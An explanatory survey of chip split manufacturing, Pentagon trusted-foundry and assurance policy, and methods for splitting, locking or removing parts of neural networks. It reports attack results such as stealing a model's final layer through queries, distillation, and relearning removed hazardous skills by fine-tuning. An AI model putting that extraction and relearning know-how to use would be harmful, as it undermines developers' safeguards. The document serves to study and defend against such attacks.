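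The protected chips were about 9–10% smaller than the originals, because the lock removes some logic. They used 15–20% more power and were about 6% slower. The overhead was higher for small circuits such as c7552, which needed 35% more area and 70% more power.

The extended version of the paper, *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2022), proposes dropping the split. The untrusted foundry makes the entire chip and brings the key wires out to the chip's external connections. A trusted packaging plant, or whoever assembles the circuit board, then fixes each wire at 1 or 0. The paper calls this "poor man's split manufacturing". A packaging plant can cost as little as $50 million, compared with well over $1 billion for a plant that adds the back end. Each key bit needs its own connection, so a 128-bit key needs 128.

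This is ordinary logic locking with the key stored in the package. Anyone with a finished chip could examine those connections and read the key, so the owner has to trust every user. A foundry could also edit the masks to disable the lock. The paper acknowledges that danger and leaves it to other defences.

### Quantum circuits and chiplets

Researchers have since applied the same ideas to other kinds of hardware. The owner of a quantum program can divide it between two compilers, the software services that translate it for a particular machine, so that neither receives all of it. *Security Evaluation of Quantum Circuit Split Compilation under an Oracle-Guided Attack* (2025) presents an attack that puts the pieces back together. The attack restores connections step by step, using a limited number of oracle queries to test the remaining possibilities and discard those that give the wrong output,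 so it doesn't have to try every arrangement. As with Chen and Vemuri's attack on chips, the attacker needs access to something that runs the complete design.

*Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) argues that stacking chips gives designers more freedom than an ordinary split, which lets them hold back only the upper metal layers. It describes earlier work that combined k-security with a randomised layout with little overhead. For chiplets on an interposer with secret wiring, *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) concludes that the chiplet foundries cannot infer the complete system. That may be too confident, because a system has far fewer wires between chiplets than a chip has inside it, and a foundry may be able to guess much of the arrangement if the chiplets use standard interfaces.

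Some of these designs rely less on hidden wiring. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes an active interposer, which contains logic as well as wires and is made with older technology at a trusted domestic plant. The chiplets can communicate only through the interposer's network, so a malicious chiplet cannot impersonate another, even if its maker knows the whole wiring plan. The interposer can also monitor their traffic while the system runs. It protects the rest of the system from a malicious chiplet but cannot stop that chiplet's maker from copying the design it was given.

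## What the Pentagon chose instead, 2015 to 2026

The Pentagon never built the trusted back-end plant that split manufacturing would have required. After IBM sold its chip business in 2015, the department kept using the same plants under their new owner while it looked for safe ways to give commercial foundries a complete layout. Under its rules, the department still favours cleared suppliers, but it now also accepts other evidence that nobody has tampered with a chip.

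### A government plant for the upper layers

While the sale was pending, the Pentagon commissioned a study from the Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation near Washington. The institute's *Ensuring Access to Trusted State-of-the-Art Microelectronics* (2016) lists the study's six recommendations. For the newest chips, commercial foundries would use masks from a trusted supplier. For somewhat older processes that only IBM offered, the study suggested split manufacturing. It also called for a new source of silicon-germanium chips, more research, support for accredited suppliers and revised rules on trust.

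In May 2016 the institute held a seminar for congressional staff, where speakers presented split manufacturing as the long-term answer. They wanted DMEA, the agency that accredits trusted suppliers, to build the back-end plant. John Young, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, said that large chipmakers such as Intel had always refused to vary their processes for small military orders. The speakers expected commercial foundries to make front ends without disrupting normal production. That was optimistic, because a foundry would still have to stop processing each wafer partway through and share its layout rules with another plant.

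An audience member asked why the Pentagon didn't pay existing suppliers to do the work, since some already did it and would need only a fraction of the money. Mike Swetnam, the institute's head, replied that companies had always walked away, so the government needed its own plant as insurance.

The proposal gained urgency in August 2018, when GlobalFoundries stopped developing anything more advanced than its 12-nanometre process. That October, the Potomac Institute's *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) warned that the company might also abandon the trusted foundry contract, which brought in an estimated 2% or less of its revenue. GlobalFoundries had not made a profit since its founding in 2009, and either side could end the contract in any year. The institute compared five options:

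1. Put the trusted foundry contract out to bid again.
2. Build a complete foundry that the government would own and operate.
3. Buy the trusted plants from GlobalFoundries.
4. Split manufacturing between a commercial front end and a back-end plant that the government would own and operate.
5. Buy ordinary commercial chips.

The criteria were trust, the range of products, long-term viability, time to production and cost. The institute recommended only the fourth option. It argued that a government plant could finish wafers from any front-end foundry, so the Pentagon would no longer depend on one company. The government would also avoid the cost of building a full foundry and keeping it up to date.

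The savings from split manufacturing would have depended on the split layer. A split low enough to hide nearly all the wiring would have required very fine printing equipment, which the government would have had to replace as the technology advanced.

### Why the plan stalled

According to Young and Ken Colucci, who both helped review the 2015 study, the Pentagon's draft budget for fiscal year 2017 included money for split manufacturing, but in January 2016 the department moved it to other priorities, such as its "third offset" programme of new military technology. Swetnam said that two other parts of the study's plan were still funded, with about $66 million for research and $68 million for examining chips. This account comes from the plan's supporters, not from the officials who made the decision. Young estimated that the plant would take four or five years to start production, so it could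 not have solved an immediate shortage.

Engineers had doubts too. In July 2017 the NDIA working group concluded that split manufacturing would not be practical in the near future. Mask alignment and material compatibility were still unsolved. Each pairing of a front end with a back end would also in effect create a new manufacturing process. Somebody would have to develop and test that process, then adapt ready-made design blocks to it. The group cited an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing such blocks for TSMC alone. Foundries would also have to license some of their most sensitive information.

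The engineer who led the group's work on split manufacturing came from Sandia, the laboratory that had coordinated IARPA's production runs. The group therefore presumably knew that the test chips had worked, and doubted only that anyone would pay to turn the method into a routine service. Its findings weaken the Potomac Institute's claim that a government plant could work with any supplier, since each new supplier would require another round of development.

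The Pentagon does not appear to have published a reply to the 2018 recommendation, so its reasons at the time are uncertain. A Defense Science Board task force on supply-chain risks had found that the department could not feasibly pay for a trusted foundry of its own. A back-end plant would have cost less than a full foundry, but officials may have worried about its cost too. The department's 2018 budget also already funded other ways to establish trust in commercial chips. GlobalFoundries kept the contract, so the emergency the institute had planned for did not happen.

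### Checking data instead of people

The Pentagon's main alternative became known as "quantifiable assurance", in which independent reviewers search the design files and the foundry's records for signs of tampering. Those records are detailed because modern foundries measure their work closely to catch small variations that can ruin a chip. An unexpected delay between two steps might mean someone had an opportunity to alter the wafers. Production records could show that the foundry made more chips than the customer ordered. If the foundry treated a military batch differently from others, the reviewers could ask why.

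In July 2022 a congressional committee called this approach more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries, because it needs no cleared staff or classified premises. The Pentagon had told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until the new approach was shown to be at least as protective as trusted foundries. The committee feared that this standard was impossible to meet, because it is hard to prove that any security method works. It asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, for an independent review.

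Coleman assembled 27 experts and presented their consensus in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). The experts included Kerry Bernstein, who had declared in 2016 that the trusted foundry era was over for advanced chips. Others worked for companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, such as Intel and Microsoft, which both had contracts for related Pentagon projects.

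The panel called the choice between the two methods a "false dichotomy" and concluded that the most sensitive chips need both. The Trusted Foundry relies on trust in people and mainly protects secrecy. It depends on a foundry's normal practices to prevent tampering, but does not verify that they do. Quantifiable assurance mainly protects integrity and relies on trust in data, but it cannot satisfy the rules for classified or export-controlled designs, which restrict access by clearance or nationality.

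The panel also objected to the name, because assurance "cannot be measured or quantified". Reviewers can weigh the evidence about a chip, but they cannot calculate how safe it is. If a batch of wafers waited an hour longer than usual, for example, they have no formula for converting that delay into a probability of sabotage.

The method also depends on foundries collecting plenty of data and agreeing to share it. It suits new, highly automated plants and adds little at old ones that still rely on manual work. The panel thought the Trusted Foundry's controls on staff, by contrast, would be expensive and of little value in an automated plant.

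The panel therefore proposed that commercial foundries sell protections, which it called overlays, on top of their normal service. One would add the data checks, another would keep a design away from foreigners, and a third would protect classified information without needing a separate production line. Estimates of the third overlay's cost ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel did not find them credible without further analysis.

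### The foundry as a low-risk stage

Coleman's panel rated the risks at each stage of making a custom chip, taking existing safeguards into account:

| Stage | Risk of tampering | Risk to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the programme |
| Checking the design | Medium to high | Depends on the programme |
| Making masks | Medium to low | Low |
| Making wafers | Medium to low | Low |
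| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing finished chips | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration and programming | High | Depends on the programme |

"Depends on the programme" means that the likelihood of a leak depends more on the Pentagon's own decisions than on anything inherent in that stage. The panel observed that the department had concentrated on protecting masks and wafers, where the risk was lowest and the department had little influence. It had done very little at the most vulnerable stages, where it could do more. The Defense Science Board had made a similar point about design in 2005.

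If these ratings are right, split manufacturing protects the wrong stage. The designers still have the full netlist, and the packaging and test plants still handle the finished chip. The panel advised the Pentagon not to prioritize investment in security at the mask and wafer stages, and none of its 12 recommendations mentions split manufacturing.

There are reasons to doubt the ratings, though. They are the panel's judgements, not counts of known attacks, and they apply to the most advanced plants. The panel rated the consequences of a leak as only medium at the foundry but high during design, which is odd because a foundry can extract the netlist from the layout. Rating the risk to secrecy as low also assumes that the foundry wants to protect its customers, whereas split manufacturing is meant for cases where the foundry may be hostile, perhaps because a foreign government controls it.

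The panel also thought that an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip at the foundry undetected. Dorschel and colleagues' look-alike cells cast doubt on that, and swapping them might also defeat a check that the NDIA group had described in 2017, in which engineers strip finished chips layer by layer and compare photographs of each layer with the original layout. At 14 nanometres, the check requires one to five chips and costs $100,000 to $500,000, so the group suggested doing it once for each batch of wafers.

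### The military GPS chip

Quantifiable assurance grew out of a programme to build new military GPS receivers. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to jam or fake, so the military has a stronger, encrypted signal called M-code. The programme needed a custom chip that could receive M-code in a small, low-power device, but no accredited supplier had suitable technology. The programme gained access to a commercial foundry instead, according to Coleman's review.

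Department rules required accredited suppliers for custom military chips, and the Pentagon's acquisition office refused requests for an exemption. The programme then wrote an analysis of how it could protect the chip at a commercial foundry and discussed it with DARPA, Sandia and others. The acquisition office approved the plan and treated it as a pilot for other programmes.

The other obstacle was the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which restrict foreign access to military technology. The programme argued that the rules should not apply to a chip that the foundry made without military features, which the owner would load after manufacture. In 2019 the government clarified the rules, and the State Department then ruled that the chips were not subject to ITAR as manufactured. The programme invited bids that December, having taken more than two years to get access to the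 foundry.

This approach puts the secret in software, whereas redaction hides part of the circuit itself. Unlike a logic-locked design, the foundry's layout has no disguised military function to recover. The method works only for functions that run well as software on general-purpose hardware. Coleman's panel recommended separating critical intellectual property from the hardware in this way wherever possible.

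The software still needs protection once it is on the device. The NDIA group warned that if a device stores its secret software in encrypted form, an attacker who has the chip's design might work out the key. It recommended physically unclonable functions, circuits that use tiny manufacturing differences to give every chip its own number. A key based on that number does not appear in the layout. Xilinx and Intel were using such circuits in mass-produced programmable chips by 2017.

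Keeping military features out of the design does not stop a foundry from adding a Trojan to the general-purpose circuits, so the programme also required its vendors to hand over their design information for inspection. The files that the government received lacked some blocks from outside companies, which were covered by licensing agreements, so its reviewers had limited ability to rebuild the design and check it independently. The programme had secured access to a foundry, but when the panel reported in August 2023, the chip was still in design and verification, so the programme had not yet tested its protections in production.

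An AI developer could do something similar by training a general model on a commercial cloud, then adding sensitive knowledge or skills on its own machines. The cloud company would never see the additions, but it could still copy the general model, which might be most of what a thief wanted. This comparison does not appear in any of the Pentagon documents.

### Three pilot chips

The Pentagon tested quantifiable assurance through Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), a programme led by Microsoft. BAE Systems designed two chips, one of them a microprocessor for use in space, and Raytheon designed a digital transceiver. Intel made two of the three chips and GlobalFoundries the other. Design began in November 2021, and the foundries finished the wafers in May 2023.

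Coleman reports that the companies already collected nearly all the data the reviewers wanted, and both foundries delivered it. But each company used its own format, and staff had to assemble much of the material by hand. Reviewers found it hard to connect evidence from different sources, such as a list of purchased design blocks and the plan showing where each block sat on the chip. Some software suppliers required a confidentiality agreement before anyone could see their tools' output. The panel called sharing proprietary data a major barrier that might prevent wider use.

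The reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data, which suggests the checks have some value. But the pilot covered only the lowest of three planned levels of assurance and left out packaging, one of the high-risk stages. It also treated every threat as equally likely and harmful. The Pentagon had assigned the equivalent of about four full-time staff to its pilot programmes, and the panel considered the effort badly under-resourced.

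### Trusted supply in 2026

The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) drops the word "quantifiable" and requires "evidence-based assurance", meaning justified confidence based on a logical evaluation of evidence. Officials must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available, and using such a supplier counts as one piece of evidence. If none is available, officials can rely on evidence such as test results and a chip's security features, or on another method that the head of their military department or agency has approved.

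These rules leave a lot of room for exceptions. The Potomac Institute wrote in November 2025 that the Pentagon had often waived the trusted-supplier requirement because of cost or delay, and that department and agency heads could still waive it under the new instruction. The institute found no public document defining how well a trusted chip must perform.

The NSA's more detailed *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* describes three levels of assurance, based on how much a system's failure would harm the country and how important the chip is to that system. By June 2023 the agency had published guidance at all three levels for field-programmable gate arrays. It first published guidance for custom chips in August 2026, and only for the lowest level. An accompanying catalogue sorts the threats into 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats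 in ASIC development*.

Rambus, which sells chip security technology, says that under the new guidance programmes should still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should carry out extra checks on any work done elsewhere. The guidance mostly leaves secrecy to other rules and focuses on single chips in their own packages, so it offers limited help with the stacked chips and chiplets that some researchers have proposed as a form of split manufacturing.

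DMEA still accredits suppliers and publishes a list of them. It had accredited 71 by March 2016, according to the National Academies. It also accredits brokers, who obtain chips for others, according to its *Trusted Supplier Program*.

GlobalFoundries remains the Pentagon's main trusted foundry for relatively advanced chips. In 2019 it sold its plant in East Fishkill, New York, one of two it had acquired from IBM. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process in March 2023, and that September the company won a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion. Defense and Munitions' *US government awards GlobalFoundries new $3 billion, 10-year contract* describes a choice of security levels, from the company's standard protections through export-controlled handling to Trusted Category 1A, the highest accreditation. These levels resemble the overlays that Coleman's panel had proposed a month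 earlier. The panel had also found no plan to accredit any process more advanced than 12 nanometres.

Another foundry may join the list. NCMS's *Optimization of Microelectronics for Improved Maintenance and Sustainment* describes a project to prepare an American plant to make radiation-hardened chips, which can withstand conditions in space. The first step is to work out how the plant can meet export-control rules. The plant could later seek full trusted status.

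For the most advanced chips, the Pentagon has turned to Intel. Through a separate programme called RAMP-C, launched in 2021, it paid Intel to prepare its 18A process for military and commercial customers. 18A stands for 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nanometres. Intel has since completed the programme, producing and testing early prototypes for defence contractors. Those customers can now move to Secure Enclave, a programme to manufacture advanced chips in large numbers for the government. The Pentagon awarded Intel $3 billion for it in 2024, using money from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Intel describes the manufacturing as trusted but does not say in its announcement whether DMEA has accredited the 18A process.

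Intel calls itself the only American company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge chips, so the Pentagon again has few alternatives if its supplier changes its plans. The Potomac Institute warned that the department was unprepared for that possibility and questioned Intel's long-term commitment to its 18A process. It advised the Pentagon's suppliers to plan now to move to another process, because a design made for 18A could become unusable if Intel retired the process.

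## Dividing a trained model among several owners, by layer or by skill, 2018 to 2026

Chip designers split production to keep the full design from any one factory. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed splitting neural networks for a different reason, to give several owners joint control. It examined whether two or more parties could train a model together so that nobody could run it or train it further without everyone's consent.

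Cryptography already offered two ways to do this. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, and secure multiparty computation divides every number into shares that reveal nothing on their own. Homomorphic encryption multiplied the computing resources needed by more than 1,000 and secure multiparty computation by more than 24, which ruled out both for large networks. Model splitting needs far fewer resources because each party holds different weights and calculates with them as usual.

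Suppose Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. In each training step, Alice runs the input through her layer and sends Bob the activations. Bob finishes the calculation, measures the error and adjusts his weights. He then sends back the gradients, which Alice uses to work out how to adjust her own. Either can stop the process by refusing to take part.

### The model completion problem

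The arrangement fails if Bob can replace Alice's layer with one of his own. Martic and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who has everything except the missing weights, including all the training data or, for a model that learned by playing games, the simulator. They asked how much training this attacker would need to restore the original performance, and called this the model completion problem.

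They measured the difficulty as a fraction of the original training cost:

$$\text{hardness}(\alpha) = \min_{T'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C'_{T'}(\ell_\alpha)}{C(\ell_\alpha)}\right], \qquad \ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell^* + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_0$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the untrained model's error, $\ell^*$ is the best error the original training reached, and $\alpha$ is the share of the improvement from $\ell_0$ to $\ell^*$ that the attacker wants to recover. $C$ is the number of steps the original training took to reach the target error $\ell_\alpha$, and $C'$ is the number the attacker needs to reach it using retraining method $T'$. The attacker uses the fastest method available.

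As an invented example, suppose that training cut a model's error from 100% to 40% in 100,000 steps. If an attacker who is missing one layer gets back to 40% in 35,000 steps, the hardness at $\alpha = 1$ is 0.35. For $\alpha = 0.8$, the target is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52%. If the original training took 20,000 steps to reach that and the attacker takes 2,000, the hardness is 0.1. The hardness can never exceed 1, because the attacker can always train from scratch, so splitting gives little protection to a model that takes little compute to train.

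### What it cost to replace a layer

The researchers trained five kinds of network, erased one layer or block of layers at a time, and retrained. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. A3C and Rainbow learn Atari games by trial and error, and IMPALA learns 28 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated 3D environments. In every case, the attacker retrained the whole network and, separately, trained only the replacement layers while the surviving weights stayed fixed. The table gives the median amount of retraining needed for full recovery with the better of the two methods.

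| Network | Missing part | Weights in it | Hardness at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | First layer | 34,944 | 0.39 |
| AlexNet | Largest layer | 16,781,312 | 0.41 |
| ResNet50 | First layer | 9,536 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50 | Block near the end | 6,039,552 | 0.36 |
| A3C | First layer | 8,192 | 0.66 |
| A3C | Largest layer | 1,179,648 | 0.33 |
| Rainbow | First layer | 8,192 | 0.71 |
| IMPALA | Largest layer | 3,538,944 | 0.49 |

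The type and position of the missing part mattered more than its number of weights. In A3C, the first layer was twice as hard to replace as a layer with 144 times as many weights. Every later layer depends on the features that the first one extracts, so losing it disrupts the whole network. The researchers also built a small AlexNet with 7 million weights and a large one with 55 million, and found no significant difference in hardness.

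Models that learned by trial and error were generally harder to complete. A game-playing model produces its own training data by playing, and with a layer missing it plays badly, so it has to rediscover the useful situations. When the attacker had Rainbow's record of its last million moves, the hardness fell from 0.71 to 0.52 for the first layer and from 0.70 to 0.39 for the next two. Owners who split such a model would have to guard these records as well as the weights. The pattern has exceptions, since A3C's largest layer was easier to replace than any layer of AlexNet.

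An attacker who accepts a somewhat worse model spends far less. Recovering 80% of the improvement took 8–22% of the original cost for AlexNet and 1–8% for ResNet50.

Even the figure of about 40% for full recovery may depend heavily on the experimental set-up. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the hardness was exactly 0.5 for every layer of AlexNet. The original training first reduced its learning rate (the size of each adjustment) after 60,000 batches of images, and the retraining did so after 30,000. Error usually drops sharply at that point, so the 0.5 probably reflects the timetable rather than the difficulty of replacing any layer. A faster timetable might have lowered the other figures too. Martic and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds because they tried only a few retraining methods.

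The experiments also cover only Bob's situation, in which a single layer is missing. Alice has only the first layer and would have to train nearly everything else, so she depends on Bob far more than he depends on her. Dividing the model down the middle might be fairer, but the experiments did not include such a split.

### Later evidence from language models

None of the 2018 networks was a language model. Some of the most relevant later evidence comes from engineers who train models on rented computers that may become unavailable, and so want missing layers to be easy to replace. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) trained language models of 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, with consecutive blocks of layers on different machines. When a block disappeared, they replaced it with a weighted average of the blocks on either side and continued training.

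For a model with 500 million weights in six blocks, their timings imply about 10,000 training steps when no blocks were lost. With a 5% chance of losing a block each hour, the model took about 14,500 steps to reach the same quality. That run lasted 368 simulated hours, long enough for at least about 18 losses, so each loss added at most about 250 steps, or 2.5% of the training. This is far below 40%, though the comparison favors the attacker because these models were still being trained, and restoring a finished model to its best performance may take longer.

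The repair method's limits suggest which blocks an owner should withhold. It cannot replace two neighbouring blocks that are lost together, and it can replace the first and last blocks only if training has prepared their neighbours to stand in for them.

Withholding weights from many layers may work better still. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) tested an attack on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B. The attacker lacked the weights of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and trained replacements to imitate the original model's outputs. The rebuilt model was practically useless. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was above 250, compared with 12.7 for the original. One failed attack is weak evidence, however, because a longer or better one might succeed.

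An attacker's success also depends on the data they have. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes attempts to recover a protected version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, by imitating its outputs. These attempts took significant resources even relative to training a comparable model from scratch, and they worked best with text similar to the provider's own. Martic and colleagues had given their attacker all the original data, which an outsider would rarely have.

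### Guessing wires and training substitutes

A foundry that lacks a chip's upper wiring has to recover the designer's own connections. Someone with part of a model can replace the missing weights with any others that perform as well, and can use the training data to check whether the substitute is improving. Martic and colleagues do not discuss chips, but they define a successful attack as one that matches the model's performance, not its weights.

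Access to the complete model makes the attack easier, as it does with chips. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (2022) treats a protected network as an oracle and uses distillation, which trains a substitute on the network's answers. Unlike the SAT attack, which ends once only working keys remain, distillation has no end point, and the substitute just becomes a closer imitation. How close it gets depends on the attacker's resources. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers by their number of queries, their data and their kind of access. The researchers examined a defence that alters a model's outputs to make them less useful for training, and found that its success depended on which attacker they assumed.

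Some weights do have a fixed answer that an attacker can find. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the final layer of commercial language models through ordinary queries. That layer multiplies a list of activations $h$ by a matrix $W$ to give a score for every possible next token:

$$z = Wh$$

The list of scores $z$ is much longer than $h$. If $h$ has 4,096 numbers, every possible $z$ lies in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, however large the model's vocabulary is. An attacker who collects enough outputs can find that space, which reveals the model's width and the final layer's weights. The final layer is a small part of the model, but it would be a poor choice for the part that one owner keeps secret.

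### Experts that separate owners train

Owners can also divide a model by skill. Each party then has a model that works on its own but lacks the abilities the others contribute.

In Branch-Train-Merge, a method from 2022, different parties train copies of one language model on different data. The combined system averages the copies' predictions for the next token, giving more weight to the copies that suit the text. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) instead joins the separately trained parts inside a single mixture-of-experts model.

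One scheme starts with a public model with 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert beside the public one in every layer. The owner then trains only the new expert and a routing vector, which indicates the kind of text the expert should handle. Because the public weights stay frozen, every new expert learns to work with the same public expert and, indirectly, with the other owners' experts. To combine the experts, someone puts them all into one model and stacks their routing vectors to form the router. When the new experts were trained without the shared public expert, the average score on a set of standard tests fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

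The researchers played the part of the separate owners themselves. With public text and three specialised collections (mathematics, code and educational text), the results were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary joint training, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary joint training, same data, twice the computing | 51.5 |

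Keeping the data apart therefore meant that FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points lower than a model trained on all of it, but the pooled model needed twice as much computing. With equal computing, FlexOlmo scored higher. It takes more computing to run than an ordinary model of the same basic size; a later version with three active experts used 2.5 times as much per token.

An owner can withdraw by having its expert removed. When Shi and colleagues removed an expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. But an expert can reveal some of its training data. Given the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, the mathematics model on its own reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost exactly, and the joined model reproduced 0.7%. A model not trained on them reproduced 0.1%.

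FlexOlmo keeps the data private but not the model, because every owner hands over its expert and whoever assembles them holds all the weights. That party can also decide which experts to include and who may use the result, a known problem with any scheme where someone has to join the parts.

Branch-Train-Merge could avoid this, because it combines only predictions. Each owner could keep its copy at home and send next-token probabilities, so that nobody held every copy. Shi and colleagues do not propose this arrangement. It would sacrifice some quality, and every owner would see the user's text. The owners would not have joint control, since each could still run its own copy.

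### Confining a skill to removable weights

FlexOlmo's experts are separate from the start, but other methods train a single network and concentrate a chosen skill in weights that the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which weights each piece of text can change. Training on ordinary text proceeds as usual. For text on the chosen subject, the training code blocks or reduces changes to weights outside a reserved region, so the network learns that subject mainly in that region.

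A developer could instead filter the sensitive text out of the training data, which works well if they can find all of it. In tests on a 28-million-weight model of children's stories, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of forests and trees. When they labelled only some of the relevant stories, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did. They attribute this to "absorption", in which the reserved region, once it has begun to specialise, also stores much of what the model learns from the unlabelled stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories.

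A test on virology, in a model with 700 million weights, was less convincing. Deleting the reserved region raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 1.69 on specialist biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. The researchers repaired it with a little ordinary training, then retrained it on two biology examples. The loss was then 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. Some of the removal lasted, but most of the initial effect was general damage.

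Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads (units that relate tokens to one another) and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. They also switched these off while the model trained on some of the other text, so it learned to manage without them. They then measured how much biology text an attacker needed to bring the model back to the level of one trained normally:

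| How the developer removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million |

The method made training about 5–6% less efficient. Restoring the skill took far more effort than after ordinary unlearning, but still much less than training a model. The attacker mixed the biology text with an equal amount of other text, for a total of about 184 million tokens, or 5% of the original 3.7 billion.

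*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 5 billion weights in which each sensitive subject has its own small module. One training run produced a model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which the operator could switch on or off in any combination. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as training a separate model on filtered data. Training separate models would have taken five times as much training for the five versions compared.

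When half the training data had no labels, the model without its modules still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Much of this ability comes from general knowledge of language, and the filtered models scored 85% by the same measure. The retraining attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it is weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do. The researchers had also not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

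These methods require training a new model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead started with finished mixture-of-experts models. They added eight new experts to each layer, moved dangerous knowledge into them through further training, and used ordinary unlearning to remove what remained elsewhere. On a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, deleting the new experts cut the score on a test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. The general knowledge score fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%.

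After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the biology score was 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with ordinary unlearning alone rose back to 78.3%. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the complete model with the new experts in place, then deleted those experts, which had absorbed much of the relearning. They had also removed life-science material from the fine-tuning data. This did not test an outsider's attack, because an outsider would have only the reduced model and could train it on biology directly. On another model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The clean-up lowered it to 29.6%, but fine-tuning raised it again to 55.0%.

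Developers can also make a missing skill harder to relearn, as Martic and colleagues had suggested in 2018. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) left medical text out of the main training data and periodically adjusted the weights during training to make the model worse at predicting such text. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore normal performance as after filtering alone. This method creates no removable part, so a version with the skill exists only if the developer trains one separately.

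With removable modules, the developer holds the complete model and decides who gets which version. The NDIA group's proposal to put a chip's secret logic on a separate piece of silicon likewise left the designer with the complete design. A developer could instead give the module to a second owner, so that using the sensitive skill required both parties. None of these papers proposes that, and it would work only if the developer deleted its own copy, which the second owner could not easily check.

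## Keeping a key or a small secret part of a model in trusted hands, 2020 to 2026

A company that sells an AI model may have to run it on hardware it does not control. Some customers will not let their data leave their own servers, a self-driving car cannot wait for a distant data centre to reply, and secure machines cost more than ordinary ones. Whoever controls the hardware can copy any weights stored on it. Since 2020, researchers have tried to protect against this by withholding either a key or a small fraction of the weights. Without the key, the weights give wrong answers. The withheld fraction stays on the company's own server or in a trusted execution environment on the customer's machine.

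### Networks that need a key

In 2020 Chakraborty and two colleagues published the hardware-protected neural network (HPNN), the first scheme to lock a network with a key held in hardware, according to *RBNN* (2021). The owner trains the network with the key in place, and the customer's device holds the same key in secure storage. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) explains that the trained weights work only with that key.

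In HPNN, a neuron's output depends on both its ordinary inputs and the key. A simple version of this idea would use one key bit $k$ to decide whether to reverse the sign of the neuron's sum:

$$y = f\left((-1)^{k} \sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ are the inputs, $w_i$ are the weights, and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the sum is 3, the neuron outputs 3 when $k = 0$ and 0 when $k = 1$. The key bit acts much like the XOR gate in a locked chip.

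Many phones and cheaper devices have no secure storage for a key, so *RBNN* derives the key from a physically unclonable function in the device's memory. In *Older and Wiser*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) deliberately age the authorised chips and fine-tune the network to suit them. In their tests, networks kept nearly all their accuracy on authorised chips and scored 10% on others, the same as guessing among ten categories. *Deep-Lock* (2020) protects the weights with steps borrowed from ciphers, and a wrong key gives random answers.

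Those results apply when someone runs a locked network without changing it, but a thief could also retrain it. Deep-Lock's designers report that their lock withstood fine-tuning. The result of such a test depends on how much data and computing power the thief has.

A thief might also search for the key. With a lock like HPNN's, a key with only a few wrong bits probably disturbs only a few neurons, so accuracy would rise as the thief got closer to the right key. With the chip lock SARLock, accuracy doesn't show how close a key is, because each wrong key fails on just one input. The same should be true of Deep-Lock, since any wrong master key gives random answers. But Deep-Lock works with existing hardware, so the device presumably has to restore the original weights before using them, and its owner could then read them from memory.

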